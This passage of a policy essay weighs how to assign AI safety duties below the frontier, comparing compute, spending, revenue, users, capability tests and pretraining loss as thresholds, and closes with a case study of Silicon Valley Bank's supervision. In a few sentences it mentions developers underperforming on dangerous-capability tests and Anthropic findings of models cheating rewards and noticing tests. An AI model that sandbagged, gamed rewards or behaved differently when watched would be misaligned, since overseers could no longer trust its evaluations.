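In the journal version, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) extend the result to firms that invest in performance as well as safety, and find that a rule on the maker alone never backfires. They stress that this is theory and does not measure the effect of any actual law. The game has only one maker. If adapters could switch to a rival's safer base model, a maker that stopped investing would lose business, so competition should weaken the effect. The game also treats the two firms' work as interchangeable, which understates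 the effect. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of a firm that adapts a general model to summarise doctors' notes and cannot easily find the weaknesses it has inherited from that model. Such a firm might pass its own tests and still sell a product less safe than the rule requires.

Many enterprise models in the United States follow a similar pattern. The state frontier laws place no duties on Cohere, while state rules on automated decisions can bind a bank that uses its model. The EU's approach is closer to the last row of the table, since makers of general-purpose models must at least document them for the businesses that build on them. Handing responsibility to the customer therefore works only if the enterprise developer keeps some duties, such as testing the base model for bias and prompt injection and sharing the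 results with the customer.

### A ban that ignores size

For some harms, the duty does not depend on the developer's size. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The text quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it, and contains no threshold for compute, revenue or users. The ban also applies to general products. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such images, for example abuse detection.

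A threshold would make no sense for the EU's ban on AI nudification, because even a small image model can make these pictures and a single one is enough to harm its victim. Large developers can be responsible too. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose picture-editing feature led to large numbers of sexualised deepfakes on X in the winter of 2025–26, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*.

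Only the penalty varies with company size. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A developer whose models produce only text has to do almost nothing to comply with the ban, while one that sells an image generator has to build safeguards however few customers it has.

Rules are harder to enforce than to draft. The day after the EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still available there. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but small and obscure operators are the hardest to reach, and a rule that exempted them would have missed much of the problem.

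### When the enterprise setting disappears

The case for different duties rests on the enterprise setting, where customers are known and workplace rules and contracts apply, but developers do not always limit their models to that setting.

Cohere sells Command A+ to businesses but has also released its weights. Anyone who downloads them is outside the workplace controls that justified the low ratings for malware and child sexual abuse material, and can remove the Safety Modes by fine-tuning. Cohere's outside security tests protect customers who install its containers, but they don't prevent a stranger from using the model to do harm. The risk of catastrophe is low mainly because Command A+ is a weak model by current standards. That is a good reason for light duties, but it would apply equally to a weak consumer model.

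Amazon also designed Ergo for business use and released its weights, but Ergo is close to the leaders in software engineering. If it is similarly strong at hacking, designing it for companies does nothing to stop someone from downloading it and using it in an attack. An enterprise developer that publishes its weights should therefore have the same duties on dangerous capabilities as any other open-weight developer with an equally capable model.

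Resale raises a different problem because it can bring an enterprise model to the general public. Suppose a telephone company buys a model, runs it on its own servers and offers it as a free assistant to five million subscribers. The users now include children and people in distress, and no employer limits what they ask. The telephone company, unlike the developer, can see the conversations, so it should monitor them, handle complaints and report incidents. Under the EU's one-third guideline it would not become the provider of the model, but it would still be responsible for the assistant as a product.

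If the duties stopped there, the developer could leave all the work to the reseller, as the maker does in Laufer and colleagues' game. A developer that knowingly supplies a consumer service should also test the model for harms to consumers, or tell the buyer clearly that it has not. Alternatively, it could forbid consumer use in the contract and take on only the duties that suit a workplace. The ban would have little effect unless the developer also checked what its customers sell, which it can do without seeing any conversations.

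## Compute, money or capability: what should decide a developer's tier

A law needs some way to decide which developers below the frontier owe safety duties, whether those duties are lighter than the frontier's, different or equal. Regulators cannot test every model in depth, so they start from a number that companies already have or can easily produce. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before they choose a metric. Their two examples suit different aims. Training compute gives a rough estimate of what a model can do, while the number of users shows how many people a faulty model could harm.

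A proxy is also more useful if the figure is available before the model can do damage and if someone other than the developer can check it.

| Proxy | What it measures | When the figure exists | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of a training run | Roughly before the run, exactly after it | The cloud company, if the developer rents its chips; otherwise an auditor with the logs |
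| Cost of a training run | Size of the run and the price of chips | Roughly before the run, exactly after it | An auditor |
| Yearly spending on AI research | Scale of a company's whole research effort | After the year ends, though budgets give an estimate | An auditor |
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | After the year ends | An auditor or a tax authority |
| Number of users | Reach | After release | The developer, for a model on its own servers; nobody, for downloaded weights |
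| Tested capability | What a model does under test conditions | After training, and again after each change | Skilled testers with access to the model |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before post-training | During pretraining | Testers who have the pretrained weights and a shared text |

### Counting operations

Of these proxies, compute is the one regulators can use earliest. A developer plans a large training run months ahead, so a regulator can require it to have security in place before the weights exist.

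Counting a developer's compute is harder than it looks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan list questions that a legal definition would have to settle. Developers often train a model partly on text written by another model, so one question is whether the compute used to write that text counts. Others are whether to count the compute used for a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier copy, or for an experimental technique that fails to improve the model. If models one day keep learning after release, some of the compute that customers use might count as well.

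These details can decide a company's tier. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a total of 9.5 × 10^25. Counting another 10^25 used to produce synthetic text would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26. One state could therefore treat the model as a frontier model while a neighbour with the same nominal threshold did not. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such gaps, and regulators to respond with audits that take up staff time without making anyone safer.

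### Why equal compute no longer gives equal capability

Even an exact count of training operations would now be a poor guide to what a model can do. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the usual assumption was that about 99% of the operations went into pretraining, so that a bigger run meant a better model. Four developments have since weakened the link between compute and capability.

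Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. In effect,

effective compute = operations × efficiency of the method

If a new method is three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 operations achieves as much as an older run of 3 × 10^26. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many techniques help little in small runs and more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A small developer that copies a leader's published methods may therefore gain less from them, so low compute is still some evidence of low capability.

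Reinforcement learning after pretraining has a larger effect on capability than its share of compute suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that all post-training used 10 to 20% of a model's compute in 2025. If that held for o3, post-training added at most a quarter to the compute used for pretraining.

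Distillation matters most for followers, because a small model's compute count leaves out the operations used to train the large model it imitates. A company that trained both is still in the higher tier because of the large one, but a rival that bought the large model's outputs through an API and trained only the small one is not. Small models can be very strong. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later, and they doubt that any of the mini models used 10^26 operations.

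The last development is compute that the user spends when the model answers. A system can reason for longer, or try a task many times and keep the best attempt. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 5% chance of success, twenty tries give a 64% chance of at least one success and sixty give 95%. Repeated tries help only where the user can recognise a success, which is easy for someone trying to break into a computer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length. Neither the EU threshold nor the since-revoked American executive order counted the compute used to run a model, and a developer cannot report that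 compute when customers run the model on their own machines.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10^26 line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave the clearest evidence so far that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan and his co-founder Sam McCandlish also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Many of those models used far less, and some had advanced the frontier.

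The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification by McCandlish. A broader definition of training would therefore bring these models back above the threshold only if it also counted things like synthetic data.

"Most" allows for exceptions. Commenting on that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, using more than 10^26. As an outsider, he guessed that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that the models below that threshold included Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

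Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations. If Mythos or Fable crossed that threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer regardless of how much compute its other models used. But it would not have to publish a frontier model report on a new Claude model below the threshold, even if that model was the most capable available when released. If none of Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, the company would have no duties under the law.

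The disclosure implies that a 10^26 line will miss nearly all developers behind the leaders, including those with dangerous models. A company that can copy published methods and learn from a leader's outputs should need less compute than the leader did. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek V3.2 below even 10^25, which fits that expectation.

The gap could widen. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limit on its pace of research might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. That would surprise people who set the line expecting each generation of models to be much larger than the last. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer who had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger. Some probably were, but most of the 2026 models were still below the line.

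### The dispute over a 10^25 line

One response is to lower the threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier models.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected the next day. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals (EconoTimes,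 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

Sacks is right that such a line would reach much smaller companies. At 2023 prices, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the price falls as chips improve. The imaginary company in the earlier comparison of laws, which used 3 × 10^25 operations and sold to banks, would move from having no American frontier duties to being in the first tier. If those duties cost about as much as The Future Society's estimate for the European ones, the company would pay more than €1 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of a run at the threshold.

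Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is weaker. Four days after he made it, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, so those models were less than ten times above the proposed line. Both figures may be accurate, because a few flagship runs can be far larger than the runs behind most releases. But if models at 5 × 10^25 can advance the frontier, a line at 10^26 misses some models that Sacks would want the rules to cover.

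The 10^25 line would put a weak model from an inefficient start-up in the higher tier and leave out the much stronger DeepSeek V3.2, a flaw that neither side stressed. Adding a test of company size, as Anthropic's request for "large developers" suggests, would exempt the start-up but still leave out DeepSeek.

Safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The evaluators who would check the models could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote on X that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit.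 If so, start-ups would pay less than Sacks fears, but the audits would do little for safety.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating a bill shows Congress what a company is asking for. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws.

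Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability needs no tiers, because whoever causes the harm pays for it. But limited liability weakens the threat of damages for a small developer.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest sorting companies rather than models, based on a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute. Financial and insurance regulators already work this way, because products in those industries also change faster than the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build models at the frontier.

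A yearly spending total avoids most of the counting problems, since the accounts include the cost of failed runs, synthetic data and restarts. It also suits risks that are not tied to any one model, such as a rival stealing an unpublished algorithm or an employee sabotaging a safety system. Regulators could watch for both from the day a company entered the tier, without waiting for a model to cross a threshold.

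Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this part of their argument. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, a company's total compute is a better guide to its abilities than the size of its largest run. The second and third levels of the July FRONTIER Act apply a version of this idea by counting AI spending over 36 months. But a company reaches those levels only after crossing 10^26, so the bill keeps the weakness of the compute threshold.

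Defining the total is still difficult. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) considered the related problem of how to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, and wanted a definition that companies could not escape by renaming their work. The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does, but then safety research uses up the same allowance as capability research. Their own definition exempts some safety and product work, and counts doubtful cases as capability research. For tiers, counting everything would be easier to audit, but it could put a cloud company that mainly runs other people's models in the same tier as Anthropic.

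The more serious objection to a spending trigger is that developers below the frontier reach strong capabilities on far smaller budgets. A spending line high enough to cover only the five to ten leading firms would have left out Z.ai, despite the hacking ability of its GLM-5.3 model. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote about the newest risks, which should appear first at the companies that spend most. Their trigger suits those risks, but it is a poor way to find companies that later reproduce known dangers for less money.

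The cost of a single training run is a narrower measure of spending. California's failed SB 1047 included a floor of $100 million in compute costs, added after critics complained that its 10^26 threshold would reach ever smaller companies as chips became cheaper. A cost floor prevents that, because a model drops out of the tier once it becomes cheap to train. But a dangerous model would drop out too, even though more people could then afford to make one like it.

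### Revenue and users

Revenue measures how much a company can pay, so it is a good basis for setting fees, fines and the frequency of audits. But it is weak evidence about a company's models. Amazon earns most of its revenue from other businesses, and a laboratory funded by investors may have almost none. Revenue figures also lag behind a company's growth. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $50 million to $2 billion in a year would count as small until the following January, by which time it might have released several models.

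Few proxies are as easy to check as revenue, because every company has audited accounts or can be required to produce them. This supports using revenue to share out the costs of regulation, but not to identify dangerous models.

The number of users is a suitable measure for the harms of ordinary use. If a model summarizes job applications unfairly, doubling the number of applicants roughly doubles the harm. User numbers are a poor measure of the risk of catastrophic misuse, because one capable attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. Many enterprise and open-weight developers also do not know how many people use their models. Download counts, for example, leave out the customers of any company that hosts the model. A regulator could ask hosting companies and large customers for figures, but the total would still be an estimate.

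### Testing what a model can do

A test of dangerous abilities measures what the other proxies only estimate. If lawmakers could run a reliable one on every model, they would hardly need the rest. Ball and Ramakrishnan give two reasons why lawmakers cannot rely on testing alone. Experts do not yet agree on which properties are dangerous, particularly in models that might deceive their developers. And one purpose of regulation is to gather evidence before a dangerous ability appears, but a capability tier applies only after a test has found one, when the weights already exist and may have been stolen.

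A test result also depends on how hard the testers try. The same model does better with more time to reason or better tools, so a rule has to set a budget for each test, with a margin for attackers who spend more. Companies have an incentive to try less hard. Kaplan argues that a developer cannot easily fake a low score on a general index, because it would have to make its product worse or lie. That protection is weaker for biological weapons or hacking, because customers do not pay for those abilities and a half-hearted test would not hurt the developer's sales. Outsiders should therefore run those tests, or at least repeat them.

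METR's review of the latest public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This is less of a problem below the frontier, where a test that has become too easy for the leading models can still separate a model that completes half of it from one that completes none, as UK AISI's simulated company network did for GLM-5.2. Capability may therefore be a more practical basis for tiers below the frontier than at it.

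### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed a different yardstick. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both.

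Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits on loss, and to cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss is useful for this because it sums up broad ability in one number, can still distinguish between models that have topped out ordinary benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations does not capture.

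Loss would be a poor way to sort trailing developers into tiers, partly because companies measure it on different scales. OpenAI's figures are around 0.9 and Anthropic's are below 0.32, but each company used its own text and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Companies also split text into tokens differently, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes. To compare models, a regulator would need a secret text and access to the pretrained version of each model, which many developers never release.

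The second difficulty is that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, and followers can catch up there. The figures that 机器之心 takes from Kaplan's article show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's scale) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. The same problem could arise below the frontier, because loss would reflect little of what reinforcement learning added to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model has no pretraining run of its own to measure.

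Loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Either can make the loss look worse without hurting the finished product.

His last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models that went through the same post-training, misaligned behaviour was most common in the smallest, Haiku 5.5 (3.19), and least common in the largest, Fable 5.2 (2.67). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a trailing developer's small model could be less capable than a leader's but more prone to misbehave,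 and only a direct test, among the proxies above, would reveal it.

### Using two proxies together

Most laws that use more than one proxy require a developer to meet both conditions, as California does for its large frontier developers. That reduces false alarms, but a developer escapes if either proxy misses it. Suppose a compute line covers 80% of the developers with dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones, and a revenue line covers 50% and 30%. If the two err independently, the results are:

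| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 40% | 6% |
| Either condition | 90% | 44% |
| Either condition, then a quick test | 81% | 2% |

The last row assumes a test that recognises 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The numbers are invented, but they show why the order matters. Many false alarms are acceptable from a rough proxy if it triggers only a cheap test, and the full duties then fall on developers whose models the test flags. Ansari similarly considers compute thresholds useful for a first screening but insufficient on their own.

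For developers below the frontier, a regulator could begin by screening any company that crosses either a low compute threshold or a threshold for yearly research spending. Neither threshold would cover a firm that downloads a powerful model and modifies it with a few thousand dollars of computing. For such a firm, the regulator could apply the original model's test result to the modified version, and ask for a new test only if the firm had removed safeguards or trained the model further in a dangerous field.

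## When the middle tier is too light: bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

American regulators sorted banks into tiers by total assets, a simple proxy, long before anyone tried to sort AI developers. In 2018 and 2019, Congress and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks. In March 2023 one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), failed within two days of announcing a loss, and the government stepped in to stop runs on other banks. Officials and their critics still disagree about how much the lighter rules were to blame.

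### How bank rules work

A bank borrows money that it may have to repay at any time, mostly as deposits, and lends or invests it for years. Suppose a bank owns $100 of loans and bonds and has funded them with $90 from depositors and $10 from shareholders. The $10 is its capital. If the loans and bonds lose $6 of their value, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If they lose $12, the bank can no longer repay everyone. Regulators therefore set a minimum for

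capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

where a safe asset, such as a government bond, counts for little or nothing and an ordinary business loan counts in full.

A bank can also fail while it still has capital. If depositors ask for $20 tomorrow and the bank has only $5 in cash and in bonds it can sell quickly, it cannot pay them. Liquidity rules address this danger. The main one is

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows in a 30-day crisis

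which must be at least 100%. A second rule, the net stable funding ratio, requires a bank to have enough reliable funding for a whole year.

In a stress test, the Fed or the bank estimates how much capital the bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. In supervision, examiners read the bank's internal reports, question its managers, rate the bank and tell it which problems it must fix. The ratios leave little room for interpretation, but supervision depends on the examiners' judgement and willingness to act.

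Regulators tier all this by size, partly because compliance has fixed costs and partly because they fear the failure of a large bank more. When a small bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays its depositors up to $250,000 each and sells what remains. A very large bank owes money to other banks and handles their payments, so its failure can bring them down too. Bank regulators call this danger systemic risk. (The EU AI Act uses the same phrase for large-scale harm from a model.)

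### From $50 billion to four categories

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) required the Fed to set stricter standards for every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. Critics objected that this threshold covered ordinary regional banks, which take deposits and lend to local companies, along with Wall Street firms whose failure could damage the world economy. They argued that banks below $250 billion posed less systemic risk and did not need equally strict rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023).

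Congress agreed, and in 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed issued its "tailoring rule", which created four categories.

| Category | Banking groups in it |
|---|---|
| I | The eight American banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system |
| II | Others with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
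| III | Others with at least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in certain riskier activities or short-term funding |
| IV | Others with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets |

GARP (2023), an association of risk managers, points out that total assets alone put a bank in Category IV, while the upper categories depend on several measures. Category IV did not account for where a bank's deposits came from or how fast it was growing.

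According to Brookings (2023), Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the FDIC when SVB failed, had warned in an earlier speech about large uninsured deposits at regional banks and said that the 2019 changes would weaken regulators' ability to respond to a crisis.

### How Silicon Valley Bank grew

SVB served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. When investors invested heavily in start-ups in 2020 and 2021, the start-ups deposited the money at SVB. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $116 billion at the end of 2020 and more than $211 billion at the end of 2021. From the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, it grew by 271% while the banking industry grew by 29%, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure.

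The deposits were unusually likely to leave. About 94% exceeded the insurance limit, compared with 41% at similar large banks, and many belonged to companies that knew each other and shared investors. SVB put 55% of its assets into securities, more than twice the usual share, and most of these were long-term mortgage bonds. Borrowers were very unlikely to default on them, but their price depended on interest rates. A bond's payments are fixed, so its price falls when newer bonds pay more. Roughly,

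fall in price (%) = duration (years) × rise in interest rates (percentage points)

where duration is the average wait for the bond's payments. SVB held about $91 billion in securities that it had promised to keep until they matured, with an average duration of 6.2 years. Each percentage point on long-term rates therefore took about $5.6 billion off their value. A rise of two and a half points would take off $14 billion, slightly more than the bank's entire core capital of $13.7 billion. Accounting rules let SVB leave this loss out of its balance sheet as long as it did not sell the bonds.

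### How supervision lagged behind

The Fed supervises banks in separate groups by size, each with its own staff and standards. Until July 2018, a bank joined the large-bank group at $50 billion in assets. The Fed then raised the threshold to $100 billion to match the new law. According to the Fed, this delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled examination hours at SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while its assets more than doubled.

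The examiners' standard tools also suited ordinary regional banks better than SVB. One common measure compared "core" deposits with total assets. Core deposits excluded large fixed-term deposits and those placed through brokers but included start-ups' large uninsured accounts, so SVB's funding looked stable. In May 2021 the examiners rated its liquidity "strong".

SVB moved into the large-bank group in February 2021, and only afterwards did the Fed build the new supervisory team, which grew from about eight people to 20. Staff described a "cliff effect" because the team, the examinations and the standards all changed at once. They had not prepared for it, partly because senior officials worried that supervisors would "pull forward" large-bank standards to banks still below the threshold. As a result, examiners had come to treat the threshold as a limit on how closely they could examine a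 bank.

The new team also inherited the old ratings. In November 2021 it sent SVB six findings about basic weaknesses in its liquidity, but staff doubted whether they could lower a rating that colleagues had confirmed in July. The Fed first downgraded SVB in August 2022, then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement requiring it to fix its risk management. The bank failed before receiving the agreement. By then SVB had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

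### The run

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed $2.25 billion in new capital. Depositors took this as a sign of distress. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Together, the actual and expected withdrawals equaled about 85% of its deposits. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost about $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. California's regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March.

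SVB was also badly prepared to raise cash. In 2022 it did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it did not have the necessary collateral in place. The Fed judged that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

### What the earlier rules would have required

The Federal Reserve compared the rules that applied to SVB on 1 March 2023 with those that would have applied without the 2018 law and the changes that followed.

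| | SVB in March 2023 | The same bank under the earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity ratios | Neither applied | Both applied in full |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Every three months | Every month |
| Stress tests of capital by the Fed | Every two years, with the first due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 |
| Stress tests of capital by the bank | None | Twice a year |
| Losses on securities that the bank might sell | Bank could leave them out of its capital | Bank had to count them |

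SVB would have met the stable funding ratio but would have failed the full liquidity coverage ratio in each of the twelve months before its collapse. Staff also calculated a reduced version of the coverage ratio, which the 2019 rule applied only to Category IV banks with at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding. SVB reached that level in December 2022 and would have had to comply from October 2023.

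| End of month | Full ratio | Reduced ratio |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 99.3% | 102.1% |
| June 2022 | 89.5% | 101.8% |
| September 2022 | 73.2% | 102.5% |
| December 2022 | 90.8% | 103.1% |
| February 2023 | 82.6% | 102.5% |

In September 2022, SVB held less than three-quarters of the liquid assets that the full rule required, but it would have comfortably met the lighter rule.

The shortfall was about $8 billion in December and $14 billion in February. The February figures imply that the full rule would have required SVB to cover about $80 billion of outflows over a 30-day crisis. SVB faced more than $140 billion in two days. Full compliance would have covered the first day but not the second, so the rule could not have stopped the run once it began.

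The liquidity coverage ratio might have prevented the run from starting. SVB would have had to publish the ratio every quarter, and to keep it above 100% the bank would have had to buy more liquid assets or change its business in 2022, when it still had time. But SVB might also have avoided the rule. The earlier version applied to SVB only because the bank had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the Federal Reserve notes that SVB could have limited that exposure.

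Counting the losses on securities that SVB might sell would have lowered its capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the required minimum and slightly above the average for similar banks. The earlier rules would also have ignored losses on the much larger group of bonds that SVB had committed to hold to maturity.

### Whether stress tests would have helped

SVB never went through one of the Fed's capital stress tests under the new rules, because its first was due in 2024. An earlier test might have revealed little, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Fed's worst scenario for 2022 was a deep recession in which interest rates on government bonds fell to very low levels. Falling rates raise bond prices, so SVB's portfolio would have gained value in the test while it was losing value in reality.

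The bank's own tests are a better argument for the earlier rules, which would have required SVB to consider scenarios that threatened it in particular. For a bank that held so many long-term bonds, the obvious scenario was a rise in interest rates. But SVB would have chosen the assumptions. In April 2022, when its models showed that it had exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, it changed its assumption about how long depositors would stay instead of reducing the risk. It also loosened the assumptions in its liquidity tests after failing them.

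### Lighter rules or slow supervisors

The Fed's April 2023 review blamed SVB's managers, the lighter rules, and supervisors who underestimated the bank's problems and failed to make it fix them quickly. Supervisory staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. But the review's *Key Takeaways* acknowledges that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

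The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, complained that the Fed blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own rapid interest rate increases. The law firm Davis Polk described the Fed's review as a self-assessment written by its staff under extreme time pressure, and gave more weight to a later report by the Fed's inspector general.

In September 2026 the Fed announced the results of another review it had commissioned, from the consulting firm Starling. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that staff knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and that the lighter rules had not caused their delays. Examiners had believed that doing nothing was safer for them personally than making a mistake. The journalist Liezel Once (2026) reported these findings in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* and noted that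 the Fed had not released the full report.

Neither set of reviewers was neutral. Fed staff wrote the first review about their own institution. Bowman, who commissioned the second, had voted for the 2019 rule, and senators complained in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the rule's architect. Bowman defends Quarles on the grounds that he stepped down in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent. But his rules stayed in force after he left, so this is a weak defence of the rules.

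The two explanations cover different periods. Until February 2021, the higher threshold kept SVB in a group with fewer supervisors and lower expectations, so the lighter rules explain much of the lost time. After that, a larger team supervised SVB and found the right problems. The later delays were mainly failures to act, though the message about reducing burdens may have slowed some staff.

One argument for stricter rules is still consistent with Starling's findings. A supervisor can put off a decision about a bank's management, but a published ratio below 100% is harder to ignore. SVB's full ratio would have fallen below 100% in March 2022, the month by which Bowman says staff should have known. But SVB did break a numerical rule. From July 2022 it had to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own stress test, and it repeatedly failed. Supervisors accepted its description of the shortfall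 as "operational" and did not demand an immediate fix. Another ratio would have helped only if someone had enforced it, or if publication had alarmed depositors early enough for SVB to respond.

The Federal Reserve cautioned that it is hard to divide the blame between causes from a single failure. The evidence does support the weaker claim that lighter rules left SVB with less protection and gave supervisors fewer reasons to act, and that supervisors then made poor use of the powers they had.

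### Why a "non-systemic" bank became a systemic danger

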